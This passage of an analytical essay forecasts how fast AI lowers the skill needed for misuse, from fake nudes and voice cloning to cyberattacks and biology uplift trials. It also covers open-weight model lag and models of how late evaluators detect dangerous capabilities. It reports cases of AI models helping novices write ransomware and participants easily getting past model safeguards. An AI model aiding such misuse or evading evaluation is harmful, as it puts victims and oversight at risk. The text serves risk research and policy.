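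At the end of 2018, the only recorded delay was the roughly ten weeks between the opening of the Reddit forum and the release of FakeApp. By the end of 2019, DeepNude had added a second delay, of two years, and Vice had reported that some new face-swapping systems needed only a handful of pictures. The calculation for the end of 2022 is the same as in the earlier test.

| Date of forecast | Event | Rule's answer | What happened | Error |
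|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2018 | Beginners can make a fake nude photograph | Mid-March 2019 | DeepNude, June 2019 | 3 months early |
| End of 2019 | Beginners can make a face-swapped video from one photograph | End of 2021 | Website, mid-2021 | About 6 months late |
| End of 2022 | Beginners can generate a sexual clip from one photograph | End of 2024 | Sites advertise it by August 2024 | At least 4 months late |

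These small errors make the rule look much better than it is. After 2019 it always gives a date two years from now, so its accuracy depends on when somebody uses it. A forecaster who applied it to generated clips at the end of 2019 would have predicted December 2021, more than two and a half years before the sites in the 2024 audit advertised them. The rule is meant to prevent this by requiring that researchers have already shown the method, but somebody has to decide which demonstration counts. The 2018 forecast also depends on choosing to ask about photographs, which none of the forecasters above did before DeepNude appeared.

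The rule's first part holds up better. A government using it would have expected mostly sexual fakes at all three dates, and would have been right each time. It would also have expected no deepfake scandal in 2018 or 2020. This part of the rule fails when something new happens, as when a damaging deepfake reached the front pages in 2023. Applying the rule to the three Metaculus questions would have meant answering "no" each time and being right twice. Judged by its equivalent steady forecast, the crowd also favored the correct answer twice.

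A forecaster could also have extrapolated from the number of fakes. Deeptrace's figures, public by the end of 2019, imply that the number of deepfake videos was doubling about every eight months. At that rate there would have been about 970,000 by mid-2023 and 7.9 million by mid-2025. The researcher in Fortune cites estimates by the security firm DeepStrike of roughly 500,000 deepfakes in 2023 and 8 million in 2025.

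The 2025 figures match almost exactly, but this is partly luck. The forecast for 2025 rises to about 13 million if Deeptrace's two counts were six and a half months apart instead of seven, and falls to about 5 million if they were seven and a half months apart. The two companies may also have counted different things, and DeepStrike's figures are estimates that may rest on a projection. DeepStrike's article also gives annual growth of nearly 900 percent, although a sixteenfold rise over two years is a fourfold rise each year, or 300 percent. Even a perfect forecast of the number of fakes would not show how much skill each one took.

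### The hindsight objection

A fair objection is that this scoring benefits from hindsight. In 2026, the trends that continued look inevitable, and the ones that stopped are hard to remember. The best protection is to judge each forecast only by what the forecaster could have known at the time.

In November 2018, people following deepfakes were still asking, in Nieman Lab's *How The Wall Street Journal is preparing its journalists to detect deepfakes* (2018), whether the technology would keep improving or was "plateauing". It is therefore unfair to blame Verdoliva, or anyone else writing that year, for not predicting diffusion models. Later, after the first documented fraud cases, the Carnegie Endowment judged the financial threat from synthetic media to be low at the time and found that industry experts disagreed widely about how much it would grow.

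There was less uncertainty about who the victims were. Cole's first report in December 2017 was about sexual videos of women, and by late January 2018 journalists knew that FakeApp users were targeting acquaintances. In July 2019, *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* cited people using face swaps to harass journalists. Deeptrace published its figure of 96 percent later that year. The criticism of Hwang's 2020 reports doesn't depend on hindsight, because DeepNude and the Deeptrace count were both public before he wrote them. The criticism of Li depends more on hindsight, because he had no good measurements of how often viewers were fooled, and many people found Zao startling.

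The failed predictions are also evidence against a stronger form of the objection, that any warning about deepfakes was bound to come true because everything about them got worse. Crootof knew the subject well but lost a bet that covered elections anywhere in the world. Li, who knew more about making these videos than almost anyone, was also wrong. The researchers who worried about November 2020 had seen real improvements in the technology, but the disaster they feared also required a propagandist to choose a deepfake over something cheaper and the public to believe it. Forecasts about access probably did better because they depended on fewer conditions.

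## Which other capabilities are likely to follow the same path

Anyone using the image case to forecast another capability has to check whether the conditions that made the required skill fall quickly also hold there. Six seem to have mattered: the result was digital, users could see immediately whether an attempt had worked, failed attempts did them no harm, demand was large, a lawful market drove improvements in the same tools, and no step required physical materials or manual skill.

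### The six features

A digital result and a lack of physical steps usually occur together, but they make misuse easier in different ways. When the result is a file, the model's output is the finished product, and developers can train on thousands of finished examples. When no step is physical, the user needs no supplier, workshop or manual skill. A 3D-printed gun has a digital design that anyone can copy, but its maker still needs a printer, materials and patience.

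Quick feedback lets people improve by trial and error. DeepNude took about 30 seconds per image, so a user could have made 960 attempts in an eight-hour day, and anyone can see when a body looks wrong. Someone learning a procedure that takes a week gets one attempt in that time, and may not know why it failed.

Harmless failure lets people keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of working, and each failure has a chance q of ending the effort because the person gets hurt, caught or runs out of money. The chance of eventually succeeding is then

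P = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)q)

If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and failures never stop a person from trying again, anyone persistent enough will succeed. Fake nudes are close to this case, because a man can delete a bad image and try again without anyone else knowing. If each failure has a 10 percent chance of ending a person's attempts, only 53 percent of people will succeed, and if that chance is 50 percent, only 18 percent will.

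Large demand gives people a reason to turn a method into an easy-to-use product. A lawful market matters because most of the people who improved these tools wanted them for other purposes, such as colouring old photographs or editing holiday pictures. A lawful market also makes the tools harder to ban outright.

### Is the list fitted to one case?

It is easy to explain a single case with a list like this. Six yes-or-no features can be combined in 63 ways (2⁶ − 1, leaving out the empty combination), and the image case, which has all six, fits every combination equally well. So we can't tell from it whether, for example, demand mattered a great deal and feedback hardly at all.

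Fake video also has all six features on the list, yet unskilled people could make recognisable fake video only about two years after they could make fake photographs, and it is still unclear whether they can make convincing video. So the features may speed up packaging once a workable method exists, but a forecaster can't use them to predict when researchers will find one.

CSIS argues that AI is changing cyberattacks faster than other threats because cyberattacks happen online and because AI training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding. Biological threats depend on materials and experiments, and nuclear weapons need fissile material and facilities that no model can supply. This comparison gives some support to the features concerning digital work and quick feedback, but not to those concerning demand or lawful markets. CSIS was also explaining differences that people had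 already seen, so its argument is not an independent test.

The table applies the list to three other capabilities. The entries are judgments, and some are debatable.

| Feature | Fake nude photographs | Voice cloning | Cyberattacks | Making a pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital result | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Instant feedback | Yes | Yes | Usually | No |
| Harmless failure | Yes | For the recording, but not for a scam call | Partly, since a failed attack can alert the target | No |
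| Large demand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Lawful market for the same tools | Yes | Yes | Yes, in security testing | Yes, in research |
| No physical step | Yes | Yes | Usually | No |

### Voice cloning

A cloned voice is computer-made speech that sounds like a particular person. Based on the list, the skill needed to make one should have fallen about as fast as it did for fake sexual images.

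The skill needed to imitate a voice fell a long way. In August 2020, Tully and Foster's imitation of Tom Hanks sounded somewhat robotic. By February 2023, Mollick needed only a minute of speech to make his talking video, and the face and voice together cost him $11. However, the students in Mehta and colleagues' trial, published two months later, got only a vague resemblance from a free program.

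A paid product apparently did more with one minute of speech than a free program did for people with much more material, which suggests that packaging mattered for voices as it did for photographs. But nobody tested Mollick's cloned voice on listeners, so the comparison is based on impressions. After making fakes with inexpensive tools, Popa, Pallath and colleagues (2025) also conclude in *Deepfake Technology Unveiled* that voice cloning has become cheaper and technically easier. But they were studying deepfakes professionally, so their success doesn't show what an unskilled actor could do.

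Computing power is no obstacle. Puri cites an experiment in which people spotted fake speech only about 60 percent of the time, and some of the models that produced it had fewer than ten million parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a model that small takes up less than 20 megabytes, about as much as a few photographs. The experiment used prepared samples, so it doesn't show that a novice could copy a chosen person's voice with such a model.

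The timing matches less well. In 2018, Google researchers described a way to imitate a speaker from a few seconds of speech. With DeepNude's two-year delay, a good product would have arrived in 2020, but the imitation of Hanks was still robotic then. If Mollick's video is a fair guide to when good products arrived, the delay was between four and five years. Cruder products may have come earlier.

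One likely reason is that voice fraud needs more convincing fakes than fake nudes do. A fake nude can humiliate someone even if nobody believes it, but a fake call from a grandson in trouble fails unless the grandparent believes it. Voice cloning therefore had to become convincing before it was much use to fraudsters, although a

 poor phone line and a frightened listener make the deception easier. A failed call may also lead the family to warn the bank.

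Surveys don't settle how common AI voice scams are. Puri cites one by the security company McAfee in which a quarter of American adults said they had experienced one or knew someone who had. If each person would hear about any case among 30 friends and relatives, and the cases are scattered at random, a quarter would say yes even if only about 0.9 percent of people had been targeted. Many of those who said yes also can't have known whether the voice came from a computer or a good mimic.

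### Cyberattacks by people with little skill

AI models have become much better at hacking. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in 2023 models could manage tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience. In 2025 they began completing tasks that typically require more than ten years. The institute also measures the length of the tasks that models can complete on their own. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, nearly a sixfold rise in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute had earlier estimated a doubling every eight months, and that two newer models then did substantially better than either trend.

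These tests measure what models can do, not what unskilled people can do with them. An unskilled actor still has to choose a target, get a model to cooperate and turn a break-in into money without being traced, so the skill needed for a profitable attack could fall more slowly than the test results suggest.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI was making attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. They were using automated attack software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Security professionals had built this software to test their clients' defences, so a lawful market had improved the tools here too.

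The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses being exploited were new. But the skill needed for existing kinds of attack can still fall, as it did in 2019 for fake nudes, which already existed. To tell whether it has, we would need to know who carried out the attacks, which the rise in their number doesn't show. If 100 skilled attackers launch ten attacks each, the total can double because AI lets them work twice as fast or because 100 beginners join them and launch ten each. Only the second would show that the skill threshold had fallen. The NCSC's remark that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability is consistent with both explanations, because a typical attacker already has some skill.

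Two earlier cases involved people with little skill. In May 2024 Tokyo police arrested a man with no background in technology who had used chatbots to write a program resembling ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Police had no evidence that it had harmed anyone. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that somebody selling ransomware online appeared to depend on its model, Claude, to write it. The second case is more worrying because customers could get a working product without even the skill to question a chatbot. These cases show that AI can help people with little skill write such programs, but not what share of beginners would succeed.

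The NCSC's statements show how hard it is to date such a change. On 3 November its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), experts had by then seen a surge in newly discovered software flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later, the agency dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. Exploitation of new flaws and AI-assisted attacks are different measures, but the sequence suggests that even a national agency can take about two months to notice a rise.

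The NCSC's language has also become stronger. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency expected AI to change the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks but not the attackers' goals. In early December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Both assessments can be right, since attackers can still use a much more capable model to steal the same data through the same neglected weaknesses.

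Cyberattacks differ from fake images in a way the six features miss, because potential victims can use AI to defend themselves. Horne said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than 1,000 in a month. A company can install those updates to become harder to attack, but a woman can't change her photographs to stop nudification services from working on them. The list's omission of this difference is some evidence that it was fitted to images. A fall in the skill needed for today's attacks also may not last if enough organisations fix the weaknesses those attacks rely on.

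### Biology at a computer

Biology is a useful contrast because researchers have tested novices both at a desk and in a laboratory. Both kinds of trial measure uplift, or how much better people do with an AI tool than with the means they already had, in this case ordinary internet searches.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people on eight groups of hard problems that required only a computer. Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and they alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one longer task. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

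Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent, an increase of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' ratios of successes to failures. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question and no AI.

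The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, perhaps because the novices sometimes rejected good advice. A product that left novices fewer decisions might therefore have raised their scores further, much as packaging helped novices use image tools.

On one set of tasks, AI made no clear difference. Both groups had received the most important scientific paper, and the group without AI averaged 58 percent while the group with it averaged 53 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper had already removed much of the work, because people didn't have to search for it. That resembles Mehta and colleagues' view that finding the right tool was the students' main obstacle. But participants were missing part of the instructions for these tasks and some models refused to help, so this result is weaker evidence than the others.

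Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar effect for written laboratory plans. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. CSIS reports 4.7 times the odds, which usually means a smaller increase in likelihood. If 20 percent of the people without AI had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54 percent with AI, or 2.7 times as many.

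### Biology in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit from giving novices access to AI models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

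The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus used in research. Participants had to work out the procedures without help from staff. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group.

So few people finished that the trial couldn't have detected a modest effect. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. The trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing.

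The results for partial progress were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8 percent grew the cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, and people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (range 0.74 to 2.62). They designed that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is only suggestive.

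The participants weren't quite unskilled actors in the sense used here. Four-fifths were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers also supplied a working laboratory and its materials, paid people to attend, and used models without some of their usual safeguards. All of this should make their success rate higher than that of an unskilled person working alone.

Other conditions may have made AI look less useful than it could be. One of the trial's senior authors wrote in a post for METR (2026), the AI evaluation group, that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models. Forty percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. It can also take months for other developers to build useful tools on top of a new model, so the trial tested the models without such tools. Testing fake nudes the same way would have meant giving beginners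 the Berkeley researchers' code in 2017, and the result would have been little help in predicting DeepNude, which appeared two years later.

The trial's results also go out of date quickly. Companies released four new leading models while it was running, and by December 2026 the models the participants used were well over a year old.

### Whether hands-on skill is a lasting barrier

The usual explanation for the trial's result is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and struggle to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits that explanation, since a video can show a movement that text can only describe.

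A later reanalysis suggests that hands-on skill was only part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the AI group's chat records and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Participants first had to choose suitable materials and a method, which they could do entirely at a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 who ordered materials as having ordered the right ones. But many had ordered several possibilities and then used the wrong ones, so only 29 began the practical work with choices that could have succeeded.

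Twelve of those 29 people, or 41 percent, finished the task. If all 60 had made the right choices and the same share had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. The real number would probably have been lower, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the more careful workers. Perfect advice could therefore have roughly doubled the number who succeeded at most, and more than half would still have failed in the laboratory.

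The models had often given wrong advice about these choices. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift if the trial were repeated, but chat records don't show how much people's hands-on work would improve.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people treat very different skills as one obstacle. They estimate that learning basic manual techniques takes days with supervision or weeks without it, learning to carry out a long procedure correctly takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students enter an international genetic engineering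 competition each year. In their view, the expert judgment that takes longest to learn isn't always necessary to do harm.

Unlike an unskilled actor, those students had teachers, but the trial still fits this timetable fairly well. Its 39 sessions took 156 hours, about four full working weeks. By the end, more than half of the people without AI could grow cells, but very few could complete the whole sequence. A longer trial might have had a much higher success rate in both groups. If so, hands-on skill looks like a delay that patient people can overcome, and the important question is how many people would be that patient for such a purpose.

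Mistakes in laboratory work are also hard to notice, and practice doesn't remove this difficulty. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes routine laboratory work as full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Someone who makes a bad fake photograph can see that it's bad, but a novice in a laboratory may carry on for days after a mistake. AI models are getting better at interpreting such results, so this difficulty may ease sooner than the need for manual skill.

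### What experts expected

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events, when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030. An OpenAI model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey, so those forecasts were more than five years too late.

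Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many participants would complete all three main tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
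| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists were furthest off about how many novices would succeed, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work once was. Parry and colleagues say this may mean that forecasting experience is more useful than knowledge of the subject. But of the three groups, the virologists expected the smallest proportional benefit from AI, and their forecast was closest to the result. Knowing the subject may therefore have helped them predict AI's effect. Both interpretations are uncertain because the groups were small.

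The two surveys also suggest that experts don't always update as they say they will. In the first, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the virologists on the test. AI had already done so by the time of the second survey, yet the median forecast for a similar event was still 0.3 percent. The comparison is rough, because the second survey included different people and counted economic damage as well as deaths, but it gives some reason to doubt forecasts of the form "if this happens, the risk is five times higher".

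After learning the trial's result, the forecasters expected about 7 percent of an AI-assisted group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Those numbers look low given what Rodriguez and colleagues found about newer models. The forecasters may have repeated the first survey's mistake of assuming that AI would improve slowly. But they had also just seen that a high test score was a poor guide to results in the laboratory.

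### How far behind open-weight models are

A company can restrict a model it hosts when a trial shows that the model has become dangerous. METR argues that running trials every six months could be tolerable for such models, because the company can tighten safeguards afterwards. This argument doesn't apply to open-weight models, since nobody can recall the copies. The time the best open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones therefore limits how long a safeguard can delay misuse.

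In December 2026, open-weight models are months behind the best closed models. How much that delay matters depends on how fast the capability is improving. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, and open-weight models follow the same trend six months later, they can handle tasks about 41 percent as long as the best closed models can. With a delay of three months, the figure is 64 percent. Six months after a closed model first crosses a dangerous threshold, somebody could download an open-weight model that does the same.

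This calculation may overstate or understate what open-weight models can do. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, so it may be further behind on a particular harmful task than its general scores suggest. But other people can fine-tune it for that task, as they did for sexual images. The leading companies also have stronger models they haven't released, so the delay is longer when measured from a capability's first appearance than from its public release.

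Closed models do not always keep a capability from novices either. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. If that is typical, closed models already provide much of the help, and the delay before open weights arrive matters less than it seems. Companies have strengthened some safeguards since the trial.

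### The usual course or an easy case

The path that images took looks typical to anyone who focuses on tasks done at a computer. Voice cloning followed it, though later than the simplest forecast would suggest, and AI reached expert level on biology tests years before most experts expected. As with images, someone can put the difficult part of these tasks in a file and copy it.

The obstacles that slow other capabilities may also disappear. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that AI agents can already do some biological design work alone and that automated laboratories may eventually do the physical work. If customers could order that laboratory work through a website, they would no longer need the skill to do it themselves. People who commissioned fake videos similarly didn't need the skill to make them, although a laboratory may be more likely than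 a forum seller to refuse an order.

The argument that fake sexual images were an unusually easy case is strongest in comparison with misuse that takes several difficult steps. A crude fake nude took one click to make and was enough to hurt someone, and the victim had no defence. But if a harmful project has six steps and an unskilled person has a 50 percent chance of completing each, the chance of completing all six is 1.6 percent. If AI makes four of the steps certain, the chance rises sixteenfold to 25 percent. It can rise further only if the other two steps become easier.

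The same arithmetic explains how a laboratory trial can find almost no effect from AI even while AI is improving quickly. If 95 percent of people still fail at one particular step, hardly anyone finishes, however easy the other five become. Once somebody removes that obstacle, the success rate can jump, as it did for fake photographs when DeepNude appeared. Forecasters could miss such a jump if they treat the Hong trial as proof that biology is safe. However, the difficulties that remain in the laboratory are a reason not to expect biology to follow the timetable of fake nudes.

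The image case is a reasonable starting point for forecasting voice cloning and attacks that take place entirely online, with some allowance for better defences against the online attacks. For biology, it is useful mainly for the planning and design steps. Repeating the trial with current models would give the best evidence on the laboratory steps. The first trial cost $1.9 million, about the same as a leading biology test for AI, and most of the expense doesn't depend on how many models are included.

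## Writing a forecast that can be checked

Most of the correct predictions about deepfakes gave no date, so nobody could ever have marked them wrong. A forecaster can avoid this by going through six steps for a new capability and writing down the result of each:

1. State the group of people, the quality of the result, the budget and the share who must succeed.
2. Date the first demonstration by experts at that quality.
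3. Collect several past cases, including some that don't involve images and some that never reached beginners.
4. Use their delays to estimate how long a packaged product will take.
5. Adjust for physical steps, demand and restrictions.
6. Give a probability for each year.

### A worked example

Suppose that on 1 January 2018 a forecaster wants to know when unskilled people will be able to clone a voice. The past delays in this example are invented, so it shows the arithmetic but doesn't test the method.

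The group is adults who use a phone every day and have never programmed. Each gets a minute of a stranger's recorded speech, an hour to work and $20 to spend. The event happens when half of them can make a clip of the stranger's voice that passes a listening test. Listeners hear the clip beside a real recording of the speaker and say whether both voices belong to the same person. The clip passes if they say yes at least 70 percent as often as they do for two real recordings of the same speaker.

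The forecaster could date the demonstration to 24 April 2017, when The Next Web's *Eerie tech promises to copy anyone’s voice from just 1 minute* (2017) described a system from Lyrebird, a Montreal start-up. The article called the samples "pretty convincing", but the company had chosen them and nobody had tested them on listeners. If they fell short of the standard, the forecaster should count the delay from a later date, because a delay counted from April 2017 would include years of research as well as the time needed for packaging.

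Choosing past cases is harder, because every delay has to measure the same interval. Published estimates of how far open-weight models are behind closed ones measure the time between two models, and beginners may not be able to use the open-weight model either. *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, says the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills in October 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives a similar British estimate of four to seven months. Across skills in general, Epoch AI found a delay of about four months.

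The forecaster chooses four cases in which the delay between a demonstration and a product that beginners could use was six months, one year, two and a half years and four years. The delays total eight years.

The forecaster has to use judgment to adjust the past delays. The delay might be short because cloning a voice has no physical step and there was plenty of lawful demand. Scientific American reported, for example, that Lyrebird planned to sell its system for uses such as audiobooks and speech for people with disabilities. But the clip has to sound like one particular person, which is a higher standard than many first products meet. The forecaster therefore lengthens every past delay by half, which brings the total to 12 years.

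For a task with physical steps, the forecaster should estimate each step separately, since software may speed up only the desk work. The forecaster should also check whether restrictions on legitimate use would slow misuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI coding assistants became widespread among programmers within one to four years of release, while medical AI that performs as well as people in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Someone misusing medical software wouldn't wait for approval, so the longer delay would be a poor guide to how soon it could be misused.

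If a product is equally likely to appear in any month, and the unknown monthly chance is the same in every case, the probability that it appears within t years is

P = 1 − (A ÷ (A + t))ⁿ

Here n is the number of past cases that ended in a product, and A is the total of their delays plus the time the new capability has already gone without one. With one past case and no added time, this is the formula used earlier to forecast video. The delays in the four past cases total 12 years, and voice cloning had gone about 0.7 years without a product by January 2018, so n is 4 and A is 12.7. The last column uses only one past case, with a delay of two years, and adds the same 0.7 years.

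| Year | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year | The same, from one past case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 26% | 26% | 21% |
| 2019 | 18% | 44% | 35% |
| 2020 | 13% | 57% | 45% |
| 2021 | 9% | 67% | 52% |
| 2022 | 7% | 73% | 57% |
| 2023 | 5% | 79% | 62% |
| 2024 | 4% | 83% | 65% |
| Later or never | 17% | | 35% |

The calculation should also include demonstrations that never led to a product, because leaving them out makes every forecast too early. The forecaster adds their waiting time to A but doesn't count them in n. Including one that had gone four years without leading to a product, or six after the adjustment, would cut the chance for 2018 from 26 to 19 percent.

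### How much several cases help

The next table assumes that past delays averaged two years, with no adjustment and no waiting time.

| Past cases | Median forecast | 80 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 3 months to 18 years |
| 2 | 1.7 years | 3 months to 8.6 years |
| 4 | 1.5 years | 3 months to 6.2 years |
| 10 | 1.4 years | 3 months to 5.2 years |

Going from one case to four lowers the top of the range by nearly 12 years, while the next six cases lower it by only one more year. Even with thousands of cases, the range would reach 4.6 years, because the formula treats each developer's timing as largely random. If real delays are more regular than the formula assumes, a narrower range is reasonable, but it takes several cases to find out.

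The cases also have to be reasonably independent. Ten nudification websites that resell one model are one case, however many addresses they have.

### Early signs in the image record

A forecaster should decide in advance which news would change the forecast. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to do this in their survey about the laboratory trial. The median forecaster said they would raise the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. If somebody repeats the trial, anyone can check whether the forecasters do as they said.

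The record for image tools shows how long before common use each sign appeared. Common use is dated roughly here, from the reports from schools around 2024 for photographs and the forum posts of early 2026 for video.

| Sign | When it appeared | Warning before unskilled people could make a recognisable fake | Warning before common use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public code or method | Photographs, 2017 | About 2 years | About 7 years |
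| | Video, December 2017 | About 3.5 years | Up to 8 years |
| Version without programming | Video, January 2018 | About 3.5 years | Up to 8 years |
| Paid commissions | Video, by January 2019 | About 2.5 years | Up to 7 years |
| One-click product | Photographs, June 2019 | None | 4 to 5 years |
| | Video, mid-2021 | None | Up to 4.5 years |
| Advertising | Photographs, 2023 | None | About a year |
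| Inclusion in a mainstream app | Still images, December 2025 | None | None, and only days before a surge |

Public code gave the longest warning, but it is also the most likely to be a false alarm, because most published code never becomes a product for beginners. The table leaves those cases out. A version that requires no programming can also be a false alarm, as FakeApp was for convincing video.

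Commissions are a better sign that people will pay for the result, and they show what people want it for. Commissions for fake photographs gave no useful warning about AI, because people had been selling hand-edited fakes since the 1990s. Advertising and inclusion in a mainstream app came too late to forecast how much skill would be needed, and mainly help schools and police prepare for more cases.

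Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between the first advanced version of a capability and wide access to it an "adaptation buffer". She argues that governments should use it to strengthen defences, because the cost of reproducing a given capability keeps falling. Forecasts can lengthen the buffer by letting that work start sooner. On this view, early and unreliable signs may be the most valuable, if the first preparations take little money or effort. Drafting a law in response to a false alarm does little harm compared with having no law when the tool arrives.

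For current AI models, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording four dates: the announcement, hosted access, the release of the weights, and when a particular kind of user can run the model. The Chinese company Moonshot offered hosted access to its Kimi K3 model when it announced it on 16 July 2026, and released the weights 11 days later. Even at half a byte each, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory. Hosted access therefore mattered to an unskilled actor, while the release of the weights changed almost nothing directly, although it let other companies host the model without Moonshot's safeguards.

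### Capabilities developed in secret

Someone who develops a capability in secret publishes no code and has no reason to make an easy version for strangers. They wouldn't advertise either, unless they wanted a mass market. They might still take commissions, because a seller needs customers, but they could do so in private channels that researchers never see. If a small group builds a tool only for its own use, the public may not learn of it until someone has been harmed.

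A company's unreleased model leaves a similar gap. The public may first hear of a new ability when the company puts it into an app with millions of users, which leaves almost no warning. The company may not know sooner either. Pilz and colleagues point out that without rigorous testing, some dangerous capabilities may become apparent only after wide release. In these cases tests have to replace the outside signs, and the amount of warning depends on how soon the tests detect the ability.

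### How late an evaluator may be

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model the delay between an AI system crossing a danger threshold and an evaluator noticing. They place danger on a single scale and describe an evaluator's tests by a detection rate r(u), which is higher at levels that the tests cover well. If the threshold is y* and the system has reached level y, the chance that the evaluator has still missed the crossing is

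M = exp(−∫ r(u) du), taken from y* to y

With a constant rate k, this becomes e^(−k(y − y*)). Their illustration puts the threshold at level 5 on a scale that ends at 10, and systems gain one level per time step. Their results match a detection rate of 2 for the better evaluator and 0.5 for the weaker one. The better evaluator notices after half a step on average. The weaker one takes about a step and a half, and has an 8 percent chance of noticing nothing by the end of the scale.

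Suppose the evaluators have few tests above level 6, so the rate there falls to 0.1. The weaker evaluator's chance of missing the crossing altogether rises to e^(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4), or 41 percent. The better one still misses it only about 9 percent of the time, because it tested thoroughly just past the threshold. If the threshold lies where tests are scarce, both will probably miss it.

The model's numbers are invented, and Bova and colleagues say detection rates are hard to work out from real evaluations. The model also leaves out false alarms and puts every danger on one scale. Its most useful lesson is that an evaluator needs good tests both below the threshold, to see the trend, and above it, to catch a crossing that the lower tests missed.

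Bova (2025) estimates in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* that when a task takes a person twice as long, testing a model on it costs roughly twice as much. He bases this on METR's data on the length of tasks that AI models can complete. A full evaluation covers tasks ranging from those the model nearly always completes to those it nearly always fails. In his simulation, the length of task that models can manage doubles every seven months, so the cost of a full evaluation does too. An evaluator whose fixed budget just covers a full evaluation today could pay for half of one in seven months and an eighth of one in 21 months.

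In this model, evaluators who run short of money drop the hardest tasks first because those cost the most, but those are also the tasks that would show a new ability. The usual method adds up the share of tasks solved, giving harder ones more weight. On a tight budget, it detects the crossing late or never, because an AI model can't score on tasks it isn't given. An alternative is to fit a curve to how success falls as tasks get longer, and use it to estimate the task length at which success drops to half. That method had no delay in the simulations, even on small budgets.

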